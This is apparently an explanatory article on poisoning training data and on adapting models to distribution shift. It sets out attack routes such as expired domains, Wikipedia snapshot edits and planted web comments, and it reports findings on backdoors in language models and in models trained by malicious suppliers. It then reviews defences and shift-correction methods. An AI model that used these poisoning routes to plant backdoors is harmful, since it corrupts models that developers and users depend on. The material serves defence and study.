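In 2023, Carlini and co-authors examined two ways to poison datasets built from the web, one of which uses expired domains. Some image datasets contain only web addresses, and each user downloads the images separately. Some of these addresses belong to expired domains, and anyone who buys such a domain can control what later users download from it. According to a summary in *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), an attacker could have poisoned 0.01% of either of two large image datasets this way for about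 $60.

The other way is to edit Wikipedia shortly before someone takes a snapshot of it for a dataset. Editors may soon undo the change, but the snapshot keeps it. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and co-authors that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens. Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open training set, according to Graf and colleagues. That small share matters less if an attacker needs only a few hundred documents.

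Graf and colleagues studied a route that reaches far more sites, the comment sections of ordinary web pages. They did not post anything on real sites but estimated what would happen to planted comments at each stage:

1. About 3.4% of the 181,857 pages they scanned had comments.
2. Text extraction, which strips out menus and other clutter, kept 71.9% of planted comments.
3. Filters for language and quality kept 5.5% of the pages that remained.

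Multiplying these figures gives a chance of about 0.13% that a comment aimed at a random page ends up in the training set. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents in, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting. Most of those attempts would fail only because the page has no comments, so an attacker who targeted only pages with comments would need to post about 6,300. The true number could be much higher, because many sites block automated posts and the estimate covers only one set of filters. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed gibberish but kept about two thirds of the planted claims.

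### Poison Fountain

Some people now openly poison web data to protest against AI companies that collect it without permission. Nightshade, a tool for artists, subtly alters images so that models trained on them learn the wrong thing. Zhang and colleagues cite research showing that fewer than 100 such images corrupted an image generator's response to a particular prompt, and later work showing that the protection weakens if developers adapt or just process the images first.

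*Poison Fountain*, which Zhang and colleagues date to December 2025, does something similar with text and code. Website owners can redirect suspected AI crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for training, to a service that writes a new document for each request. The documents look normal but often contain false facts or faulty code. Zhang and colleagues checked 322 by hand and found errors in 68%.

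Standard filters remove little of Poison Fountain's code. In a test of the published filters behind StarCoder2, a code-writing model, 93.6% of that code passed, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. The filters check whether code is well formed, not whether it works. For text, the share that passed ranged from 0.1% to 50.8% across three sets of filters, and the rest failed because of its format, not its errors.

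Much less of this material has turned up in web collections. From January to June 2026, Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use, stored 14 documents from Poison Fountain's own address. Zhang and colleagues found none from the one independent site they could check. The total may be higher, since other sites can serve the same material under their own addresses and AI companies don't publish what their crawlers collect.

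Nobody has reported training a model on Poison Fountain's output to measure the effect. Applying the 250-document result to it would be a mistake, because those documents all trained the model to give the same response to the same trigger. Poison Fountain's errors vary from one document to the next, and clean text on the same subjects can contradict them. Its effect is therefore more likely to depend on its share of the training data, and 14 documents are a negligible share of any web-scale dataset. A campaign that repeated one false claim about an obscure subject could need far fewer documents, because little clean text would contradict it.

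## Defending a training set against poisoning

A team can control where its data come from, filter the data it receives, train the model so that a few examples have little influence, and check the finished model for backdoors. That order makes sense because repairing a model usually takes more work than rejecting a bad file.

### Controlling the sources

A *cryptographic hash* is a short code computed from a file. Any change to the file changes the code, and nobody knows a practical way to build a different file with the same code. If a dataset's publisher lists a hash for every image, people who download the images later can recompute the hashes and discard files that don't match. This stops the expired-domain attack, because the new owner of a domain can't supply a different picture with the old hash.

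Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues reported that attack to the maintainers of ten datasets, and six of the datasets now come with hashes, as the researchers recommended (*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, 2023). Hashes only help if the download script checks them, though. Two older collections of face images already had hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each collection, only one checked them.

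Checking hashes also throws away good data. One dataset, first downloaded in 2018, contained 3.3 million images. Of these, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Many of the mismatched images had probably just been resized or saved in another format. A hash that ignores small changes would keep more of them, but Carlini and colleagues warn that attackers can design images to fool it.

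Hashes don't help against someone who edits Wikipedia just before a snapshot, because the snapshot already contains the edit when it is hashed. Wikipedia could reduce this risk by changing when it copies articles and releases snapshots. Editors take about 2.5 hours on average to undo vandalism, so if Wikipedia copied its articles in random order over 24 hours, a malicious edit made at a random moment would have only about a 10% chance of being live when its article was copied. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply trusted moderators' corrections before releasing it. Carlini and colleagues estimate that lengthening this review from five minutes to a day would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%. Both methods work less well for obscure articles and small language editions, which fewer people watch.

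For data kept inside an organization, the NSA guidance recommends an append-only record in which whoever changes the data signs the change. The team checks the database's certificate before each training run and cancels the run if the check fails. This protects against an intruder who edits the labelling database, the case that called for the nasty-noise model.

None of these controls can show that a source was honest. If a spammer marks spam as "not spam", the record will still correctly show which mailbox sent the label and when. A poisoned comment like those Graf and colleagues studied is already on the page when the crawler arrives, so its hash will match at every later check. General web crawls have neither a trusted original nor a curator who reviews changes. The NSA suggests accepting a claim or caption only if it appears on many sites, which makes an attack harder but also discards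 true claims that only one site reports. It advises organizations not to use web-crawled data for now if they can't vet it.

Records of origin are still worth keeping, because they make an attack easier to undo. If the office learns that someone hijacked an account, it can delete all 500 of that account's labels without judging them one by one.

### Filtering what arrives

The simplest filters remove outliers, such as messages far from the average for their class or far from their nearest neighbours. These filters work only if poisoned examples look unusual. That is a reasonable assumption for accidental errors, which happen independently, but an attacker can coordinate the planted examples so that they don't stand out.

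In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested five such filters. The filters stopped the existing attacks the researchers tried, which didn't account for filtering, but poison designed to evade the filters got past all five. On the Enron mail, adding 3% of such poison raised a spam classifier's error rate from 3% to 24%. These attackers knew the clean training data, the test data and the training method, and the models were simple linear ones, so a typical spammer would probably do less damage. Koh and colleagues also found that regularization, which limits how closely a model fits its data, can increase the damage from poisoning. A model that can't fit a few poisoned points separately may fit them by changing how it classifies ordinary mail.

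Another kind of filter tests how each example affects the model. According to NIST, the researchers who defeated SpamBayes proposed training with and without each new example and rejecting it if accuracy falls. The basic version takes 10,000 extra training runs for 10,000 messages, although later methods need less computation. This approach also assumes that poison lowers accuracy, which is true of an attack that makes the whole spam filter useless but not of most backdoors. In a large model, random variation between training runs would hide the effect of a single document.

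A third option is to compare the data with a trusted set, but this can fail if even a small part of that set is poisoned. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, summarize earlier work in which five defences of this type failed when less than 1% of the trusted set was poisoned. One of them did worse than guessing when a single image out of 100 was poisoned. Checking by eye doesn't ensure a clean set either, as 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of poisoned images whose labels were correct.

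SAGE compares unchecked images with a small set that experts have confirmed as either clean or poisoned. A network trained on a separate image collection measures how similar two images are. Each unchecked image then gets an average of the experts' verdicts, weighted by similarity. SAGE found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images in every test of attacks without triggers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. After filtering, those attacks succeeded at most 5% of the time, and the filter discarded less than 2% of the data. But SAGE needs a few confirmed examples of the poison, so it is more useful after an incident than before one.

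*TraceGuard* (2026) tries to detect the relationships in the data that a planted behaviour depends on, instead of looking for a strange trigger. After filtering and retraining, its measure of attack success was at most 1% in 13 of 19 test configurations, at most 10% in 17, and above 10% in the other two.

Poisoned examples are harder to catch when they are fluent and on topic. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 ordinary mathematics exercises and tried three anomaly detectors and a language model acting as a judge. Most configurations found none of the poisoned examples. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report an attack on fine-tuning data that survived all 11 data-level defences they tried, including filters given a full description of the attack. But their main datasets were entirely poisoned, so a good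 filter had no clean examples to keep. An office that adds a few outside examples to its own mail is in a better position.

A filter's errors also matter more when poison is rare. Suppose 250 of a million documents are poisoned, and a filter catches 99% of the poison and wrongly flags 1% of clean documents. It removes about 10,000 clean documents along with about 248 poisoned ones. Losing that many clean documents may be acceptable for web text, but someone who reviews the flagged documents by hand will find only about one poisoned document in 41.

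### Certified defence by partition and vote

Filters can fail against a new attack. A *certified* defence comes with a proof that no attack below a stated size can change a particular answer, however clever the attack is. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, gave a method that works with ordinary neural networks:

1. Compute a number from each training example's own content and use it to assign the example to one of, say, 50 groups.
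2. Train a separate model on each group.
3. Give every new message to all 50 models and return the answer with the most votes.

Because a message's group depends only on its own content, adding a message can't move any other message to a different group. Each planted message therefore affects only one model and can change at most one vote. Suppose 35 models classify a message as spam and 15 classify it as legitimate. Nine planted messages could flip at most nine of the 35 spam votes, which would still leave spam ahead 26 to 24, but a tenth could produce a tie.

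The proof also works in reverse, which is useful because the office's training set may already be poisoned. If the vote is 35 to 15, removing any nine examples would not have changed the answer. So if an attacker planted no more than nine, clean data would have given the same answer. That answer could still be wrong, since the certificate shows only that the poison didn't change it.

The proof holds only if training is exactly repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples and fix the random choices in advance. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, and may affect two models. A certificate that covers nine planted examples therefore covers only four altered ones.

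Their published results show how much the guarantee depends on the task. The third column gives the number of added or removed examples at which half of the test images were still classified correctly and certified.

| Training data | Models | Changes tolerated | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1,200 | 448 | 95.85% |
| | 3,000 | 509 | 93.36% |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 50 | 20 | 89.20% |
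| | 100 | 4 | 55.90% |
| 50,000 small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50 | 9 | 70.16% |
| | 250 | 5 | 55.65% |
| | 1,000 | None | 44.52% |

Digits can be learned from very little data. With 3,000 groups, each model trained on only about 20 digits and was right half the time, but the vote was right 93% of the time. Photographs need more examples, so splitting them into more groups made the models worse faster than it added votes. Even with 50 groups, accuracy was 70.16%, below the 77.69% that ordinary training reached on the same photographs in the *ε-Softmax* experiments, where about 40% of the labels were wrong. The networks differed, but this is still a large loss of accuracy for protection against nine images in 50,000.

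Protection reduces accuracy much less if the attacker can change only labels. Every model can then learn from all the images without their labels, and the method has to divide only the labels into groups. With 1,000 groups of CIFAR-10 labels, Levine and Feizi certified half of the test images against 392 flipped labels and kept an accuracy of 89.02%. This version offers no guarantee against planted images.

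*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves on the basic scheme by giving each example to several models in a planned pattern, which yields stronger certificates. There may not be much more to gain. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is right, no defence can beat partition and vote by more than a constant factor, as long as the models in the vote learn from as few examples as possible.

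### What the vote costs

Training many models need not take longer than training one, since each is trained on only part of the data. In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) also made each model smaller as the number of models grew. They trained 16 models on 1.28 million reduced-size ImageNet photographs in 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for one large model. The 16 models were slower to use, taking 119 seconds to classify 50,000 photographs, compared with 15 seconds for the large model. Larger batches reduced these times to 78 and 14 seconds.

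These savings depend on small models being good enough. In experiments, 250 planted documents were enough to create a simple backdoor. Protecting against that many would take a lead of at least 500 votes, which requires at least 500 language models even if they always agree. Splitting a training set of 260 billion tokens among 500 models would give each about 520 million, less than a tenth of what any model in the backdoor experiments trained on. If the developer instead kept every model large, each answer would take 500 times as much computation.

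Fine-tuning may be a more realistic use, because its datasets and training runs are smaller. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends the vote to generated text and calculates how many poisoned examples an attacker would need to force a particular output. It gives the first certificates for an agent's tool calls and for training a model to follow instructions or human preferences.

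The vote also has a drawback that faster computers won't remove. If the office has only 20 messages from the tax authority and 50 models, at least 30 of the models will train on none of those messages, so the vote may misclassify new ones. The method resists poison by giving little weight to patterns found in only a few examples, and some of those patterns are correct and important.

### Looking for a backdoor in the finished model

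A team that downloads a trained model may have no data to filter. It can still try to reconstruct a trigger by searching for a small change that makes the model give the same answer to almost any input. NIST notes that this approach generally assumes a fixed pattern in a fixed place, such as a coloured square in the corner of a photograph. A trigger that varies with the image, or that is an ordinary object such as sunglasses, may go undetected. Another approach is to train a second model to recognize poisoned models, but this requires first training thousands of example models for it to learn from.

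Finding a trigger doesn't prove that anyone planted it. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found small patches that act like backdoor triggers in models trained on clean data. An attacker can exploit such a patch whatever its origin, so the model is worth repairing, but the patch is poor evidence that the supplier poisoned the data.

Inspecting a model and finding no backdoor doesn't prove much either if the person who trained it may be dishonest. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that a malicious trainer can produce a model that looks exactly like an honestly trained one but lets anyone with a secret key make it misclassify an input by altering the input slightly. This attack requires control of the training, which someone who only plants documents doesn't have. A company that buys models should therefore choose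 its suppliers carefully and not rely on inspection.

### When a backdoor looks like any other feature

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that no method can recognize backdoors in general. They pasted hats onto some of the cat photographs in ImageNet without changing the labels, and the trained model then tended to classify other things as cats when a hat appeared. But an unpoisoned dataset might also include a few cats in hats, and the model would learn the same association from them. An attacker may not even need to alter the training data. A model trained on unaltered ImageNet can classify a photograph as "tennis ball" once a tennis ball is added, whatever else is in the picture.

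If an honest dataset and a poisoned one can be identical, examining the data cannot tell them apart. Every defence must therefore assume something about either the clean data or the attack, and Khaddaj and colleagues identify what several common defences assume. Filters that look for clusters in a network's internal representation assume that poisoned examples are separate from clean ones there. Trigger reconstruction assumes a trigger of a certain size or shape. Partition and vote assumes that the patterns needed for good accuracy each appear in many examples. An attacker who knows that filtering or trigger reconstruction is in use can try to break its assumption. If the assumption behind partition and vote is false, the vote's guarantee still holds but the model becomes less accurate.

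Their own proposal assumes that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. A feature here is anything an input either has or lacks, such as a hat. Let g(k) be the model's average performance on examples with the feature when exactly k other such examples are in the training set. The feature's strength is the gain from one more:

strength at k = g(k + 1) − g(k)

Sky or grass is a weak feature because thousands of photographs contain it, so one more teaches the model little. A trigger that works after a few examples is strong. To measure feature strength directly, the researchers trained 100,000 models on random halves of a poisoned CIFAR-10 dataset, but their practical method uses an approximation that needs much less computation. The method flags the examples that contain the strongest feature and removes them.

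They defend the assumption by arguing that any stronger feature would make a better trigger, so a defence would have no reason to remove the planted one instead. This is a good argument for investigating the strongest feature but a weaker one for deleting it automatically. They note that photographs of a rare dog breed also improve a model's performance quickly, and the office's few letters from the tax authority could do the same.

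Defence is still possible despite this argument, because a team usually has information beyond the data itself. Provenance records may show that one account supplied all the cats in hats. The team can also decide that adding a hat should never change the model's label from dog to cat, and train the model accordingly, without knowing how hats came to be associated with cats.

### Removing what the model has learned

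Once a team knows which examples are bad, it can delete them and retrain. *Poison forensics*, which NIST describes, traces a deployed model's failure back to the training examples that caused it. Retraining a large model is expensive, so researchers also work on *unlearning*, which tries to reverse the effect of the bad examples on the existing model.

Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, did this for models that summarize documents. They first estimated how strongly each training example affected the model's loss on 1,000 clean documents. They then searched the most influential examples for signs of manipulation, such as a hostile summary of a friendly article. Finally, they adjusted the model to make the summaries they had flagged less likely, the opposite of normal training. On average, this restored 85.3% of the original behaviour with between a sixth and a quarter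 of the computation needed for full retraining.

The method assumes that poison has an unusually large influence on how the model handles clean documents. This assumption fits the attacks in the study, which changed ordinary summaries and poisoned 2.5% to 50% of the fine-tuning data. The method may work less well against a backdoor, because clean documents don't contain the trigger and the poison may hardly affect how the model handles them.

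If the team can't identify the bad examples, it can continue training the model on clean data, though this removes some backdoors only slowly. If it knows what the planted behaviour is, it can correct that behaviour directly. Auditors can sometimes discover the behaviour by questioning the finished model. Draganov and colleagues found that such audits detected some of the poisoning that every filter had missed, but did worse when the behaviour depended on a trigger.

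### Testing a defence

Any test of a defence should include an attacker who knows how it works. The five outlier filters looked effective until Koh and colleagues designed poison to get past them. When Thota and Nilizadeh tried four ways of hiding poison from their own method, the share of behaviour it restored fell only from 85.3% to between 78% and 82%, which is more reassuring than the first figure alone. The office could give a colleague the filter's code and settings and a realistic number of mailboxes, and ask them to get poison past it. If the colleague fails, the filter has passed a good test, though a more skilled attacker might still succeed.

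The test of a filter is how a model trained on the filtered data behaves, because a filter that removes 90% of the poison may still leave enough for a backdoor. The model's accuracy on clean data matters too, because a filter can stop any attack by deleting nearly everything. In tests by Han and colleagues, only one competing method was clearly better than SAGE at suppressing backdoors, and it discarded so much data that the model's accuracy fell below 50%.

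A filter's false alarms also need to be reported at the threshold the team will use. Many studies instead report how well a filter ranks poisoned examples above clean ones. If every clean message scores below 0.2 and every poisoned one scores between 0.3 and 0.4, the ranking is perfect, but a filter that removes messages scoring above 0.5 will remove nothing.

Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, found this problem in filters for documents that a language model looks up while answering questions. These documents are not training data, but the same mistake is possible with a training filter. Of 21 published evaluations, 12 gave no false-alarm rate at the setting in use. In at least eight, the researchers had built the poison in a way that made it easy to detect, for example by repeating the target question word for word. Without that clue, the filters could still rank the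 documents but no longer removed the right ones. Kumar and Sahaym's own scoring method also failed against an attacker who knew about it.

Tests should vary the number of poisoned examples separately from their share. The NSA recommends adding clean data to outnumber a small amount of poison, which barely helped against the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted. In the experiments by Draganov and colleagues, by contrast, success depended on the share: 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. A team can find out which case it faces with three training sets:

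| Training examples | Poisoned examples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 1% |

If the attack works equally well in the first two, the number of poisoned examples matters, and adding more clean data won't help much. If it works in the first and third but not the second, their share of the training set matters. Each test needs several training runs, because chance can decide whether the model learns the backdoor when the number of poisoned examples is close to the minimum needed.

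A test for a backdoor also needs enough attempts to use it. If none of 300 messages containing the trigger gets past the office's spam filter, the true success rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, a spammer who sends a million messages would get about 10,000 delivered.

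## Preparing a model for data that differ from its training set

A model trained on clean data can still perform badly when the data it meets later are different. When spammers began spelling correctly, the error rate of the office's spelling rule rose from 5% to 25%, although every training label was correct. To correct for such a shift, a learner has to know or assume that something about the data has stayed the same.

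### Three kinds of shift

The probability of receiving a message x with the right label y breaks down in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y given x) = P(y) × P(x given y)

The three standard types of shift differ in which of these factors changes.

| Type | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of messages, P(x) | The right label for a given message, P(y given x) | The office opens a sales branch that receives far more invoices |
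| Label shift | The share of each class, P(y) | What each class looks like, P(x given y) | The mail provider starts blocking most spam, of every kind, before it arrives |
| Concept shift | The right label for a given message, P(y given x) | Possibly the whole mix of messages | Staff subscribe to a newsletter that they used to report as spam |

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) recommends assuming label shift when the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. During an epidemic, pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray as before, but a patient with a cough is more likely to have it. Someone who assumed covariate shift would wrongly keep that probability fixed.

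The type of shift also depends on the model's inputs. A person who reads the whole message would label a well-spelled scam as spam both before and after the shift. The spelling rule checks only whether words are misspelled. For this rule, better spelling in scams is a concept shift, because the share of well-spelled messages that were spam rose from 6% (40 of 630 in every 1,000 messages) to 29% (240 of 830).

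Unlabelled deployment mail is enough to correct covariate shift or label shift, provided the office is right about what has stayed the same. It can't reveal every concept shift. Suppose the newsletter makes up 10% of the mail both before and after the staff subscribe. The incoming mail looks the same whether or not they want the newsletter. A learner without new labels must therefore treat the newsletter the same way in both cases, and will be wrong about 10% of the mail in one of them.

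Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan prove a general version of this limit in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023). Let λ be the lowest sum of training error and deployment error that any single rule can achieve. In the newsletter example, λ is 10%, because every rule is wrong about the newsletter either before or after the change. Without deployment labels, no learner can guarantee a deployment error much below λ. In this example, a few new labels would show which rule is right after the change, and the office can get them just by asking the staff.

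### Reweighting the training data

*Importance weighting* corrects covariate shift by multiplying the loss on each training message by a weight:

weight = probability of the message in deployment / probability of the message in training

Suppose invoices make up 10% of the training mail but 50% of the mail at the new branch. Each training invoice gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and every other message gets 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. Rule A is wrong about 20% of invoices and 2% of other mail, while rule B is wrong about 4% and 6%. On the training mail, rule A looks better, with an error rate of 3.8% against 5.8%. With the weights, the error rates become 11% for rule A and 5% for rule B, which are the rates they would have at the branch.

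The weights matter because neither rule is best for every kind of message. If one rule were best for all of them, ERM would find it without weights, given enough data.

Weights become very large when something common in deployment is rare in training. If invoices were only 0.1% of the training mail, each would need a weight of 500. A sample of 1,000 messages would contain about one invoice, which would count for as much as all the other messages together. If it were unusual or mislabelled, it could determine the choice of rule. A common measure of this problem, the effective sample size, is the number of examples divided by their average squared weight. With invoices at 10% of the training mail, 1,000 messages are equivalent to about 360 unweighted ones. At 0.1%, they are equivalent to about four. If the training set contains no invoices, weighting cannot make up for their absence.

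The office must also estimate the weights. It could train a classifier to tell training mail from deployment mail, using equal amounts of each. If the classifier gives a message a 90% chance of coming from deployment, the weight is 0.9/0.1 = 9. At 99% the weight is 99, so when the probability is near 100%, a small error in it causes a large error in the weight. Such high probabilities are more common when the classifier has more features to use.

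### Correcting for a new share of spam

Label shift is easier to correct because the learner needs only one weight per class. Suppose a filter trained on mail that was half spam gives a message a spam probability of 0.8, but only 10% of deployment mail is spam. Out of 100 training messages with that score, about 80 were spam and 20 were legitimate. In deployment, spam is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 times as common as in training, and legitimate mail is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as common. The same score now covers 16 spam messages for every 36 legitimate ones:

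corrected probability = (0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1.8) = 0.16 / 0.52 ≈ 0.31

The filter should therefore deliver the message instead of blocking it. *Bayesian Quantification with Black-Box Estimators* (2023) gives the general formula, which multiplies each class's probability by its new share divided by its old share, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The correction assumes that the original 0.8 was accurate for the training mail.

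The office can estimate the new share of spam without labelling any deployment mail. Suppose that on labelled mail held back from training, the filter flags 90% of spam and 5% of legitimate messages. Under label shift these two rates stay the same, because spam still looks like spam. If the filter now flags 13.5% of incoming mail, the share of spam s must satisfy:

0.90 × s + 0.05 × (1 − s) = 0.135

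This gives s = 10%. Counting the flagged messages would have given 13.5%. With more classes, the same calculation uses a *confusion matrix*, a table of how often the model predicts each class for each true class. Lipton and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the true class shares as the amount of data grows, even if the model is biased or inaccurate, as long as the matrix is invertible. With two classes, this means the filter must flag spam and legitimate mail at different rates.

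A poor filter still makes the estimate unreliable. With 1,000 unlabelled messages, chance typically moves the flagged share by about one percentage point, which moves the estimate above by about 1.3 points. If the filter instead flagged 50% of spam and 45% of legitimate mail, the typical error in the estimate would be about 31 points. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) describes the same problem for confusion matrices in general, because inverting one can amplify slight errors.

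*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes an alternative that uses the filter's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no decisions. The office guesses a share of spam, corrects every message's probability for that share, uses the average of the corrected probabilities as its next guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing. This method uses more of the information in each prediction, but it assumes the filter's probabilities are correct.

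Both methods can mislead the office when an opponent changes what spam looks like. Suppose 10% of the mail is spam, but the filter catches only 40% of it because the spelling has improved. The filter then flags 8.5% of all messages, and the equation gives a spam share of 4% instead of 10%. Correcting for that share would make the filter more lenient when it already misses most of the spam. *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts* (2019) includes a term in its error bound for this kind of change, and collecting more mail doesn't reduce that term.

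This kind of correction also doesn't work for a class that is missing from the training data. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) points out that a learner can't make sound inferences about a class without training examples of it.

### Planning for an unknown shift

If the shift hasn't happened yet, there is no deployment mail to compare. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) instead minimizes the worst-case loss over a set B of possible deployment distributions, which the user must describe. For a model θ, the formula is:

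minimize over θ: the maximum over Q in B of E_Q[loss(θ, example)]

Here E_Q is the average when examples come from distribution Q. If B contains only the training data, this is ordinary ERM.

The choice of B largely determines the answer. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) survey the main options in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*. One is to include every distribution whose mean and variance are close to those of the training data. Very different distributions can share a mean and variance, so this set contains implausible ones however much data the user has. The other common option is to include every distribution within a chosen distance, or radius, of the training data. With a *φ-divergence* as the distance, an imaginary adversary may change how much each training example counts but can't invent new ones. A *Wasserstein distance* measures how far the adversary would have to move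 the examples, so it allows new messages, such as slightly reworded spam.

In the office example, two reasonable choices of B lead DRO to different rules. Suppose first that B contains every reweighting of the training mail in which no message counts more than six times as much as before. This includes the coming change in spelling, in which well-spelled spam rises from 40 to 240 messages in every 1,000. But it also includes reweightings that make all the sender rule's mistakes six times as common. The worst-case error is 6 × 5% = 30% for the spelling rule and 6 × 8% = 48% for the sender rule, so DRO keeps the spelling rule.

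Now suppose B contains only futures in which spammers spell better and nothing else changes. The worst cases are 25% for the spelling rule and 8% for the sender rule, so DRO picks the sender rule. That is the better choice if more than 17.5% of spam will be well spelled. In this example, knowing what is likely to change is more useful than allowing for change in general.

If the radius is too small, B misses the real shift, and if it is too large, the model loses accuracy by guarding against shifts that never happen. Kuhn and colleagues note that if the radius shrinks to zero as data accumulate, DRO can end up at the ordinary solution. Shrinking the radius makes sense when the only concern is a small sample, but not under shift, which more data doesn't fix. The office could instead measure how much its mail changed between earlier years and choose a radius that would have covered those changes.

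Allowing a small share of completely arbitrary deployment data may seem the safest choice, but it can make the problem meaningless. Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, point out that if losses have no upper limit, even 1% of arbitrary data can make every model's worst-case loss infinite. They therefore find a bounded region that holds most of the data and let the adversary add examples only there. Within that region, the worst-case loss is:

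(1 − ε) × average loss + ε × highest possible loss

Under the 0-1 loss, a spam filter that misclassifies at least one possible message has a highest loss of 1. If this is true of every filter, the penalty is ε for all of them, and they rank the same as under ERM.

### Known groups and stable relationships

*Group DRO* uses groups that the user already knows about and minimizes the average loss on the worst one. Suppose the office divides its mail into well-spelled spam, misspelled spam and legitimate messages. The spelling rule misclassifies all well-spelled spam. If the sender rule's mistakes are unrelated to spelling, its highest error rate is 10%, on legitimate mail, so group DRO picks it. Its error rate on any mixture of the three groups is then at most 10%, because an average can't exceed the largest value in it. This guarantee doesn't cover a new group or a change within an existing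 one.

*Domain generalization* covers the harder case in which a model is deployed in a new environment, such as another hospital or office branch. Many methods look for relationships that hold in all the training environments. In spam filtering, mail from outside the address book may often be spam at an established branch, but at a new branch with an empty address book, nearly all mail comes from outside it. Links to fake login pages indicate spam at both. *Invariant risk minimization* (IRM) tries to find features for which the same final classifier is best in every environment, so it should favour the links. CORAL makes the means and correlations of the model's features similar across environments.

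These methods assume that a relationship that held across past environments will hold in the next one. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) stresses that nobody can test this assumption in advance. Ignoring differences between environments can also discard useful information, for instance when two branches disagree about whether a newsletter is spam. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) studies this case, in which the right label varies between environments, and recommends using information about the environment when making predictions.

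### Plain training is hard to beat

Koh, Sagawa and co-authors built a benchmark of ten datasets with realistic shifts, which they describe in *WILDS* (2020). For each dataset they measured how far ordinary ERM fell under the shift, then tried CORAL, IRM and group DRO. Five of the ten show the pattern:

| Task and measure | ERM without the shift | ERM with it | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
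| Find tumours at a new hospital (accuracy) | 93.2 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| Name animals at new camera sites (F1 score) | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Classify land use from satellites (accuracy, worst region) | 48.6 | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| Rate product reviews by new users (accuracy, 10th percentile of users) | 71.9 | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| Detect toxic comments (accuracy, worst group) | 92.2 | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |

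Group DRO beat ERM only on the toxic comments, the only one of the ten datasets where every test group also appeared in training and only the proportions could change. Group DRO is meant for this case. For this task, the figure without the shift is the average over all comments, so the gap between it and 56.0 shows how far accuracy on the worst group can fall below the average. CORAL and IRM also improved on this dataset, but Koh, Sagawa and colleagues attribute this to their own software, which gave these methods more examples from small groups.

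Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had reached a similar result with DomainBed, a benchmark of seven image datasets. They hid one environment at a time, such as all the cartoons, and trained on the others. They gave nine methods, including ERM, the same 20 random trials to find good settings, and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. When they chose settings using held-out data from the training environments, ERM averaged 67.0% accuracy and the best method, CORAL, averaged 67.2%. No method beat ERM's average by more than one percentage point, regardless of how they chose the settings. They suspect that ERM did better than in earlier studies because of larger networks, more varied training images and careful tuning.

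Colored MNIST shows why choosing settings is so hard. In this dataset, a digit's colour is related to its label, but the relationship differs between environments. When the researchers chose settings using data from the hidden environment, IRM scored 70.2% and ERM scored 58.5%. Both scored about 52% when the researchers used only data from the training environments. IRM could apparently learn to rely less on colour, but the researchers could not tell from the training environments which settings would make it do so.

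More recent comparisons have only partly changed this picture. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* cites a 2025 result in which ERM++, a better-tuned version of plain training, beat all the recent specialized methods on DomainBed. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks on tasks that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They compared ERM with eight specialized methods under the same conditions, and trained a reference model directly on data from the target environment.

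| Task | ERM | Best specialized method | Trained on target data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognize actions in a new kitchen | 63.0% | 68.1% | 74.5% |
| Recognize actions by humans, animals or cartoons | 67.9% | 71.4% | 91.7% |
| Diagnose motor faults under new conditions | 69.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% |
| Judge sentiment in a new dataset | 65.6% | 66.6% | 75.2% |

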